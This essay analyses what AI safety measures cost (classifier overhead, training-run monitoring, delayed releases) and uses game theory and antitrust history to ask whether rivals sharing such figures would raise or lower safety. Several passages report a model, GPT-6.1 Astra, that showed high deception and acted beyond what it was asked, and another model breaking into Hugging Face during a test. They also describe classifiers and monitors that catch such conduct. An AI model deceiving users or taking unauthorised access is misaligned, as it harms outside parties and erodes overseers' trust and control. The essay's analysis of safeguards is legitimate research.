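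Other methods reduce capability less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial documents about AI behaviour to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing training. According to the 2025 survey, an earlier study compared several ways to reduce the tax and found that merging models worked best, though a slight loss remained. Merging can be as simple as averaging a model's parameters from before and after safety training.

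Some researchers have found gains in capability. SafeChain reported better reasoning on some tests, although Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, people preferred the trained models' answers even though scores on some standard tests fell, so the same training could count as a cost or a benefit depending on whether a developer measured test scores or people's preferences.

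### Refusals and computing power

A classifier that screens requests and answers can leave the model's own abilities unchanged, so its costs arise elsewhere. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting information about chemical weapons. Two classifiers, both adapted from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests the guarded model blocked 95 percent of attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14 percent for the unguarded one.

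The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic acknowledged was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had tuned to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44 percent of traffic. No company could sell a product that refused so often, however little computing power the screening used.

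Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7 percent overhead from Anthropic's public prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the user and 607 from the model. At the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. An average exchange therefore cost about 6.7 cents on Sonnet, and the classifiers added about 1.6 cents. The unrounded amounts give an overhead of 23.8 percent, almost exactly the published figure.

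Anthropic's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. It uses a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier for further checking. Anthropic ran the system for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with blocking turned off, and it flagged 0.05 percent of them.

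Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's computing overhead at 3.5 percent of what the previous classifiers used, and at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running the model for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. A rival that mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate the overhead more than threefold.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent, from the original 0.38 percent of requests to about 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 0.073 percent for the previous generation of classifiers in their own comparison, and from that rate the drop is about a third. An intermediate design refused only 0.036 percent of requests but used about eight times as much computing power as the final one. Anthropic appears to have accepted about 140 more refusals per million requests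 to save that computing power.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring the company's own models during training and testing for behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft. Detectors check every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies substantially between workloads.

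Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the monitoring takes "a fifth of the machine". That is too high, because the 20 percent is relative to the computing power used by the monitored models. If those models used 25 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would take another 5 units. A rival would need to know how much work OpenAI monitors to calculate the total computing power used for monitoring.

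### Slower answers and later releases

Sharma and colleagues include the wait for the first word among their requirements for a practical safeguard, although their headline results cover only computing power and refusals. Their output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it, so users can start reading at once. If it had to inspect the complete answer first, users would wait at least 20 seconds to see an answer that took 20 seconds to write. Small delays also add up when a model works alone on a long task. A check that takes a fifth of a second at each step adds 40 seconds to a 200-step job.

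Delayed releases can cost far more. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

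*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. This improvement was closely related to the model's misbehaviour. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

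This delay is hard to quantify. Ray describes a cancellation and Beaumont a postponement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers may have waited only a month or so for something as good as GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a replacement, they would have lost the whole improvement. It is also unclear how much of the wait to attribute to safety. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them, so a developer that cared only about profit might also have held the model back.

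In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had found signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety, so the same decision could appear in both its safety spending and its capability cost. OpenAI also acknowledged in the August announcement that tighter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays".

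Delay can outweigh the other costs. If a new model would add $200 million a month to a developer's profit, delaying it by a month and a half costs $300 million. The hypothetical developer in the previous section spends that much in a year on alignment and control research, interpretability and evaluations combined.

### What a rival can infer from an overhead

Suppose it costs developer A $4.00 to serve a million tokens without safeguards, and A charges $6.00. A classifier with 23.7 percent overhead adds about $0.95 and leaves A a margin of $1.05, while one with 1 percent overhead adds $0.04 and leaves $1.96. Because the overhead is a marginal cost, it affects the price A can afford to charge.

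Developer B can look up A's price. If B runs a similar model and guesses that A's basic cost is about $4.00, it needs only the classifier's overhead to estimate A's total cost. If B then learns that A uses the expensive classifier, it can work out that A loses money at any price below about $4.95. If B has the cheap classifier and the same basic cost, it can charge $4.90 and still earn $0.86. A could match that price only by selling at a loss, finding a cheaper classifier or removing the one it has.

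B could also use the overhead to predict a price cut. If A mentions that it will replace the expensive classifier with the cheap one in June, B knows that A can then lower its price by $0.91 without reducing its margin. B could cut its own price first, or decide against a cut in May because A could match it a month later.

These inferences are only as accurate as B's guess about A's basic cost. If that cost is $3.00, the expensive classifier brings the total to $3.71, and A has much more room to cut its price than B thinks. A one-dollar error in the basic cost matters more than the entire overhead. A rival that knows only the overhead percentage therefore learns fairly little, though frontier developers probably have decent estimates of one another's costs.

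A could also reveal its basic cost by accident. Suppose one of its researchers mentions an overhead of 23.7 percent, and a colleague later remarks that screening costs 95 cents per million tokens. B can divide 95 cents by 0.237 to calculate that A's model costs about $4.00 per million tokens to run, though neither employee mentioned that figure.

Sharma and colleagues calculated Anthropic's published 23.7 percent overhead from list prices, which include profit, so it may differ from the overhead in Anthropic's actual costs. The true overhead was higher if Anthropic earned a higher percentage margin on Sonnet than on Haiku, and lower if it earned a lower one. A rival that knew the typical length of a request could have made the same calculation from Anthropic's price list.

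### Research result or business cost?

The results in *Safety Tax* are plainly scientific. Huang and colleagues used public models and named tests, so other researchers can repeat the work, and the scores don't describe what any company pays to serve its customers. Anthropic's classifier papers are closer to business information because they draw on real traffic, but customers can read them as easily as rivals can. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also appears in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The 1 percent estimate is a poor guide to Anthropic's current costs because it is for Opus 4.0, an older and more expensive model than the one in the month-long trial.

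The overhead a safeguard adds to a live product is a business cost, even if a scientist measured it. If A told B and C every quarter how much screening added to the cost of its best-selling model, the figure would be recent, specific to one product, and hidden from customers. The DOJ associates these features with harmful exchanges. OpenAI's 20 percent figure is also a live overhead, but OpenAI published it, and it covers internal work rather than the cost of serving customers.

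Developers can sometimes report the scientific part of a result without the commercial part. When Cunningham and colleagues write that a new system uses 3.5 percent of the computing power of the old one, other researchers learn that the method is a large improvement without learning what Anthropic pays to run either system. Reporting the new system's cost as a percentage of the total cost of serving a current model would add little to the science, and rivals could use it to estimate a profit margin.

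Forecasts for unreleased models are the most sensitive. Suppose A tells B that screening will add 15 percent to the cost of its next model, and that extra safety tests have moved the launch from March to May. B has learned something about A's future price and knows that it has two more months without a new competitor. It could then delay its own launch or a price cut. Until the model exists, researchers would gain little from the forecast, because nobody outside A can test it. The Portuguese banks exchanged similar information when they told one another the interest margins they intended to charge.

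The same applies to delays. If OpenAI had privately warned its rivals in early September that GPT-6.1 Astra might not be released in October, they could have adjusted their plans while customers were still expecting a new model. With the public announcement, customers heard the news at the same time as rivals and could renegotiate or look for another supplier.

### Why the figures may not apply to another developer's model

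A classifier's percentage overhead depends on the price of the model it guards. On the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, their classifiers add about 24 percent to the cost of Sonnet. The same classifiers would add less than 5 percent to the cost of a model five times as expensive as Sonnet, and nearly 90 percent to the cost of Haiku. A developer with an expensive model could therefore truthfully report a much lower overhead than a rival with a cheaper one, even if both ran identical safeguards.

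The overhead also depends on how customers use the model. The sampled exchanges had long requests and short answers, and the classifiers had to process all of that text. If customers instead sent 500 tokens and received 2,000, most of the cost would come from generating Sonnet's answers, and the overhead would fall to about 6 percent. A company whose customers upload long documents therefore can't assume that its overhead will match that of a company whose customers ask for stories. Probes are further limited because each one reads a single model's internal activity, so a different model would need its own.

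Test scores vary just as much. Huang and colleagues tried SafeChain on three reasoning models, all built from the same original model, and got these results:

| Model | GPQA score before and after SafeChain | Harmful answers before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

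DeepSeek32B lost only one point, which is two questions on this version of the test. LIMO32B lost eight and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the SafeChain examples, written by a larger DeepSeek model, resembled what it had already learned. But DeepSeek32B's harmful answers also fell by much less than those of s1.1-32B, and a rival that saw only the test scores would not know this.

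Frontier models probably differ from one another more than these three do. If A reported that safety training lowered its model's GPQA score by one point, B could not tell whether A had a better method, a more suitable model or weaker safeguards. To interpret A's classifier overhead, B would also need to know how expensive A's model is to run and how long its customers' requests are. A has more reason to keep those facts secret than the overhead.

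## How shared cost figures could lower or raise safety

If A, B and C agree on common definitions and learn enough about one another's models to interpret the figures they exchange, they could use the figures to cut safety together or to assure one another that nobody is cutting it. Which is more likely depends on how a developer's profits change when it is safer or less safe than its rivals.

### The premises of downward coordination

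The argument that an exchange would lower safety has five premises:

1. Safety is costly.
2. Customers or regulators reward a developer for being safer than its rivals.
3. Every developer would earn more if they all cut safety together.
4. Each developer is afraid to be the only one that cuts.
5. Shared figures remove that fear, and they expose any developer that departs from the common level.

Some safety measures cost so little that rivals would gain little by colluding to cut them. A developer whose classifier adds 1 percent to the cost of running its model would save almost nothing by weakening it. Rivals have more reason to shorten testing, because a month's delay for extra tests can cost more than a year of safety research. If they coordinate to reduce safety, they will probably start there.

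Customers reward only some kinds of safety. Felstead (2025) acknowledges in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. A bank will pay for an assistant that doesn't leak its clients' records. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a chemical weapon, and it can't easily check whether the refusals work.

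Developers gain from jointly cutting safety spending only if customers have no better alternative, including not using AI. If safety mainly affects which developer customers choose, the developers can all cut spending and keep roughly the customers they had. But if hospitals and banks adopt AI only when they think it is safe enough, a joint cut shrinks the whole market, and the developers have no reason to agree to one.

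A developer has reason to fear weakening a safeguard alone only if customers would notice. If they can't tell, it can cut without its rivals' cooperation. Coordinating to lower safety therefore requires customers who notice when one developer is less safe than another but keep buying when all of them get worse together. This is plausible when customers are businesses that compare suppliers before signing a contract, but less so when no buyer inspects the safeguard.

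It is also unclear how much the figures would reveal. Suppose developers A and B have an understanding to limit safety spending, and A breaks it to win customers with a safer product. A will advertise the improvement, so B would find out even without a quarterly call to share cost figures. But B could learn about it earlier from the call, while A is still paying for the improvement and months before any customer benefits.

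### A market that rewards safety

An example with only A and B shows how much this warning matters. Each chooses high or low safety every quarter. The profits below are invented and are in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses high | 20, 20 | 26, 18 |
| A chooses low | 18, 26 | 24, 24 |

A earns more with high safety whatever B does (20 instead of 18 if B chooses high, and 26 instead of 24 if B chooses low). B is in the same position, so competition leads both to choose high safety, although each would earn 4 more if both chose low. If they made this choice only once, seeing each other's cost figures would not change what either chose.

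Over many quarters they can do better for themselves. Suppose both choose low, and each plans to stay there until the other switches to high, after which it will choose high for good. If A switches, it gains 2 for one quarter (26 instead of 24) and then loses 4 in every later quarter (20 instead of 24). Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight that A puts on next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. A stays low if the later losses outweigh the gain:

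4*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *d* ≥ (26 − 24) ÷ (26 − 20) = 1/3

If B takes *k* quarters to notice and respond, A collects the extra 2 for longer, and the condition becomes *d* to the power *k* ≥ 1/3. With a four-quarter delay, *d* must be at least about 0.76. Getting the data sooner therefore makes it easier to keep safety low.

At ordinary interest rates, how quickly B notices hardly matters. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.976, and it would stay low even if B took eleven years to notice. Speed matters because the AI market is unstable. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each quarter that a new model, competitor or law will upset the arrangement and make past behaviour irrelevant. The factor then falls to about 0.78, and A and B can tolerate a delay of four quarters but not five. If the chance is 40 percent,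 they can tolerate only two quarters.

Advance notice of budgets would help them most. If a better safeguard takes a year to build, and B learns of A's only when A launches it, A can sell the safer product alone for a year. If B sees the spending in A's budget at the start, B can begin building too, and both launch together. A then never earns 26, so even a very impatient A has no reason to improve. The DOJ's concern about market observability therefore applies to safety as well.

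Vague figures make coordination harder because B may miss an improvement. If B has only a one-in-four chance of noticing it in any quarter, the discount factor has to be at least two-thirds, instead of one-third, for coordination to hold.

An outsider can make coordination on low safety unprofitable even when the shared data is perfect. If developer D stays out of the exchange, keeps its safety high and takes a quarter of the profits that A and B would have made at low safety, A and B each earn 18 instead of 24, which is less than they would earn by competing. A cartel on safety therefore needs to include most of the developers that customers regard as acceptable alternatives.

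### When companies choose quality together

The game assumes that rivals would earn more by lowering quality together. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, derive this from customers' preferences. They studied proposals to exempt environmental agreements from European cartel law, but their "sustainability" can represent any quality that customers will pay for, including safety.

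In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, two companies first choose how much to invest in quality and then how much to sell. Higher quality raises what customers will pay, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Schinkel and Spiegel solve the model for four kinds of cooperation. The table applies their formulas to an invented market whose products are moderately close substitutes.

| What the companies decide together | Quality of each product | Output of each company | Profit of each company |
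| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 |
| Quality only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 |
| Quality and output | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 |

When the companies choose quality together, it falls by 30 percent and their profits rise by 3 percent. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rival. A company acting alone ignores the rival's loss, but two companies maximising their joint profit take it into account and improve their products less. Schinkel and Spiegel show that joint decisions about quality also leave customers worse off.

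Coordination on output has the opposite effect on quality. The companies can no longer compete by selling more, so they compete harder on quality and give up almost all the profit they hoped to gain. If A, B and C used their cost figures to keep prices high, they might therefore invest more in safety. But Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, extended the model to investments that also change the cost of each unit, as a classifier does. They found that whenever an agreement on output helps customers, the companies earn less than they would by competing, so they won't make such an agreement. They also found that joint decisions about quality still lowered quality.

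The main result reverses when one company's investment helps the other enough. Let γ measure how closely the products substitute for each other, from 0 to 1, and let *s* be the share of A's improvement that also makes customers willing to pay more for B's product. An improvement by A changes B's output in proportion to 2*s* − γ. When *s* is below γ/2, A's improvement hurts B and joint decisions reduce quality, but both effects reverse when *s* is above γ/2. In the invented market, γ is 0.5, so the switch comes when a quarter of the benefit spills over to B.

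Nobody appears to have measured either number for frontier AI. Spillovers could be large when a developer prevents an accident that would make customers distrust all AI models, since this protects its rivals' sales as well as its own. They are probably small for a feature that protects one developer's customers from losing their files.

Schinkel and Spiegel assume that the companies can make a binding agreement, whereas A, B and C only exchange figures. The appendix on repeated dealings is closer to the situation of A, B and C. If companies can never change their investments, they can't punish a rival that breaks the agreement, and the agreement fails. Developers can adjust a classifier within days but may not be able to change a model's safety training much before the next model, so they would find an agreement about classifiers easier to enforce.

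### A market that does not reward safety

Now suppose that customers don't care about a safeguard and that an accident at either developer hurts both. The profits change as follows:

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses high | 20, 20 | 10, 24 |
| A chooses low | 24, 10 | 16, 16 |

A and B now each earn more with low safety, whatever the other does. When they compete, both choose low safety and earn 16 each, although they would earn 20 each if both chose high safety. This is the race to the bottom that Felstead and many others fear.

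Sharing fast, detailed figures can help A and B keep safety high. Suppose both choose high and each will switch to low for good if the other does. If A cuts safety, it gains 4 for one quarter (24 instead of 20) and loses 4 in every later quarter (16 instead of 20). A keeps its safety high if *d* is at least (24 − 20) ÷ (24 − 16) = 1/2. If B doesn't learn of the cut for four quarters, *d* must be at least about 0.84. In the other market, the same kind of data helped A and B keep safety low.

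The figures also give A and B information they couldn't get elsewhere. Developers advertise safety improvements in a market that rewards them, but here a developer has a strong incentive to hide its cuts, and its rivals may not learn of them until an accident happens. The same incentive may lead it to lie about its figures. A could cut its safeguards and still report 8 percent, so an exchange meant to keep safety high depends heavily on someone checking the numbers. A could also keep spending 8 percent, but on work that achieves nothing.

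Schinkel (2023) proposes that competition authorities assess an environmental agreement by asking whether it will get an industry out of a bad position and whether the industry needs it to stay out. An agreement on high safety passes both tests in the second market but fails in the first, because competition there already delivers high safety.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without being forced to.

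In one model, two companies choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies race when this risk is low, but when it is high, at least one would gain by slowing down, so constant racing can't last. At intermediate levels of risk, they might race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.

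Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At intermediate risk, the companies can sustain mutual restraint only if this lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead. At low risk, no amount of transparency is enough to sustain restraint, and at high risk, the companies can hold back however long the lag. This supports the case for sharing information, but the companies need to see each other's progress in capability, which a safety budget doesn't show.

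A developer can raise its safety spending and still put more into capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. At first, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule raises every developer's safety share to 25 percent, the developers respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent.

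Those probabilities are assumed for illustration, and Gan's developers earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they are willing to leave customers no computing power, which real developers would not do. But the example shows why A, B and C could see one another's safety percentages rise and wrongly conclude that the race had slowed. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed.

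### Which safeguards belong to which market

Most developers are in both markets. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra, but when another of its models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was an outside company that had not accepted the risk. The table gives a rough classification.

| Safeguard | Who suffers most if it fails | Effect of competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
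| Training a model not to deceive its user | The customer | Probably raises safety |
| Protecting customers' data | The customer | Probably raises safety |
| Protecting a model from theft | The developer, and possibly the public | Mixed |
| Monitoring unreleased models | Outsiders, and the developer's reputation | Mixed |
| Screening requests about chemical weapons | The public | Probably lowers safety |

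Screening for weapons is an especially clear case. Customers notice every wrong refusal, so a developer that weakens its classifier might even attract them.

A single total for safety spending hides these differences. If A, B and C each report spending 8 percent on safety, nobody can tell whether they are sustaining work that the market neglects or avoiding competition over features that customers want. A developer could also move money from chemical weapons screening to customer data protection without changing its total. An exchange meant to prevent a race to the bottom would have to report spending on the neglected safeguards separately, but would not need to include spending on the others.

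Regulation can move a safeguard from one row to another. Suppose that in the second game a regulator fines a developer 5 for choosing low safety. If B chooses high, A now prefers high, which gives it 20 instead of 19. But if B chooses low, A still prefers low, which gives it 11 instead of 10. The developers could therefore settle at both high or both low, and shared figures could help keep both high by reassuring each that the other has stayed high, without any threat of punishment. With a fine of 7, A prefers high whatever B does, so the exchange is no longer necessary.

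### Sharing costs without coordinating

Rivals can change the market by exchanging cost figures even if they never coordinate. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, compared companies that know one another's costs with companies that know only their own. In his model, companies choose how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Shapiro found that sharing raises expected profits and total welfare but lowers the expected benefit to consumers.

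The textbook market from earlier, with *a* equal to 100, shows why. Suppose each company's unit cost is equally likely to be 10 or 16.

| Costs of A and B | Output if each knows only its own cost | Output if they share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 30.5 and 30.5 | 30 and 30 |
| 10 and 16 | 30.5 and 27.5 | 32 and 26 |
| 16 and 16 | 27.5 and 27.5 | 28 and 28 |

When costs differ, sharing the figures moves sales to the company with lower costs, which is efficient. It also narrows the range of total output from 55–61 to 56–60. This steadier output hurts consumers slightly, because they gain more from an unusually large output than they lose from an unusually small one. In this example, each company's expected profit rises by only about 0.3 percent, and consumers lose less than 0.1 percent.

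Shapiro treats the companies' costs as given, but a developer partly chooses its own. Suppose A's cost per unit is 16, including 6 for a safeguard. If B can't see A's cost, the safeguard lowers A's expected profit by 174. If B can see it, B expands and takes sales from A, and the safeguard lowers A's profit by 232, a third more. Part of the efficiency gain that Shapiro identifies then comes from customers moving from a safer developer to a cheaper one. Sharing cost figures could therefore discourage safeguards even if no developer wanted to collude.

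The effect of sharing cost figures depends on how the companies compete. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that companies do best to share their private costs when they compete on quantity and to conceal them when they compete on price. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) explain that companies competing on price conceal their costs to keep their prices from moving together. Under price competition, a visible safeguard can also be less of a handicap. If company B knows that company A has high costs, it expects A to charge more and can raise its own price, so A loses fewer customers.

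Frontier developers don't fit either case neatly. They publish prices and can change them overnight, which resembles price competition, but they commit to chips years ahead, and a developer that is short of chips can't serve every customer its price attracts. A regulator therefore can't tell in advance whether sharing classifier cost figures would make safeguards more or less attractive.

Gal-Or's result implies that companies that compete on price have a reason to conceal their costs, so it might seem suspicious if they volunteered them. Clarke (1983) similarly found that when market conditions are uncertain, companies never all gain from pooling what they know unless they can cooperate on strategy afterwards. But Clarke was writing about conditions that affect the whole market, rather than each company's own costs, and neither model includes a shared risk of catastrophe. A, B and C could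 want to share their figures because they hope to collude, because they are afraid of an accident, or simply because they want to find waste in their own safety programmes.

### Knowing too much about a race

Some researchers have argued that information can make an AI race more dangerous even when the competitors share an interest in avoiding disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety. Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

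The risk depends on how widely capability varies and on "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to another team's successful AI. At an enmity of 1, a team minds losing as much as it would mind a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What the teams know | Capability from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capability from 0 to 0.4, enmity 0.5 |
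| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 82% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 73% |

In both columns, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor each other's. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it were any safer, the team behind would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake it. In the second column, however, the teams are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

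Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, challenge this model's assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they make winning partly a matter of luck, revealing capabilities leads competitors that are far apart to compete less and competitors that are close to cut more corners. Full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are nearly decisive. A later version by Emery and colleagues about states and military technology, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes the same two effects.

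They also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the losers' models can do harm too. Teams that are behind cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. This fits frontier AI better than a race in which only the winner's model is dangerous, since the second-best model can also help someone build a weapon. Leads in today's market also don't seem decisive, because customers can switch developers when a better model appears. But a developer that expects the first company to automate AI research to win everything might behave much as Armstrong and colleagues predict.

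Experiments with people give some support to the worry about developers that fall behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical race game, in which a company moves forward by 1 each round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't, but its unsafe choices put its winnings at risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took risks in response to their rivals' unsafe choices and when they saw a chance to recover from a disadvantage. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and a board of directors may be more cautious than a laboratory volunteer. They still suggest that a developer that sees a rival's cuts in the shared figures could as easily copy them as show restraint.

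These race models all concern what developers know about each other's capability, so they apply to safety figures only when the figures also reveal capability. If B can calculate from A's safety percentage that A has doubled its stock of chips, B may discover that it is falling behind and cut its own testing to catch up. B would learn much less about the race from what A spent last year on screening for chemical weapons.

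## Past cases of rivals coordinating on safety or environmental quality

Most cases in which rivals allegedly worked together to hold back safety or environmental quality involve carmakers. Cleaning a car's exhaust costs the manufacturer money and mainly helps people who didn't buy the car, so it resembles AI safeguards that customers don't reward.

### The smog case

In January 1969 the DOJ sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since at least 1953 to avoid competing on pollution controls. Anderson (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*, a later ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists the agreements alleged in the complaint:

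- The companies would not compete in developing pollution-control equipment.
- They would assess outsiders' patents jointly, and an outsider that licensed one of them would have to offer the others equally good terms.
- They would install new equipment only on a date chosen together, which they then agreed three times to postpone.
- They would restrict publicity about their research.

One of the devices fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. Time reported that it cost the buyer only $5 to $10. General Motors had developed it and let the other companies use it for free. The DOJ alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. If that is true, rivals may agree to delay a safeguard even when it is cheap.

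The alleged scheme relied on shared designs, so the companies did not need to share cost figures. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a ruling in related private lawsuits, quotes their 1955 patent-sharing agreement, which required each company to give the others "all technical data and other information" about the licensed devices. Through a joint engineering committee, they also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless every company consented. Each company could therefore see what the others had invented and stop them from selling it. The judge considered the patent-sharing agreement itself lawful, so the dispute was about how the companies had used it.

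Anderson summarises the DOJ's explanation of the companies' motives. Car buyers would not pay more for cleaner exhaust, so ordinary competition gave the companies little reason to improve it. But a company that made a breakthrough could persuade regulators to adopt a standard its rivals couldn't meet, and then sell them licences. Fear of falling behind kept them all working on cleaner exhaust. If they exchanged unpublished results, each could see how far the others had got and slow its own research to the pace of the industry "laggard". If they also made joint statements to regulators, the regulators might never learn what the best company could do. The Ninth Circuit neither approved nor rejected this theory.

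The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) has an attached list of well over a hundred technical reports that the companies prepared or exchanged, mostly from 1967 to 1969. The reports covered subjects such as charcoal canisters, catalytic converters and valve timing. On December 17, 1968, all four carmakers presented the control systems they planned for their 1970 models. Those present could learn what a competitor intended to fit and roughly how clean its cars would be without seeing any cost figures.

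### A settlement without a finding

No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. At trial, the DOJ would have had to prove that they agreed to hold back pollution controls and that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

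The two sides settled in 1969 by a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without admitting liability. The judge who approved it, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (Curtis, 1970), observed that the DOJ's case rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory" and might have failed. He also thought the decree gave the government nearly everything it could have won.

The decree barred the companies from conspiring to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls, and required them to license their shared patents royalty-free to any applicant. For ten years it also barred agreements to exchange "restricted information", which included trade secrets, unpublished technical information and unpublished company policy about pollution controls, and it banned joint statements to regulators about emission standards. An unpublished budget for pollution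 research would plausibly have counted as company policy, so the ban on exchanging information probably covered both designs and the closest equivalent of A, B and C's safety percentages.

In 1978 the DOJ asked the trial court to extend the ban on exchanging information for another ten years. The court agreed, then reversed itself, reasoning that the energy crisis had made cooperation more valuable. It noted that the DOJ had already allowed General Motors to supply Chrysler with two prototype emission systems and engineers to advise on them. In April 1981 the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial court to reconsider, but by August the DOJ had agreed to let the ban lapse.

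In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981), the judge cancelled that deal in November because the DOJ had skipped the legally required public explanation and comment period. The modified decree of 1982 nevertheless dropped the ban. It still prohibited agreements to delay installation but expressly allowed lawful joint research. The DOJ had thus moved from restricting what the companies could know about one another to restricting their agreements.

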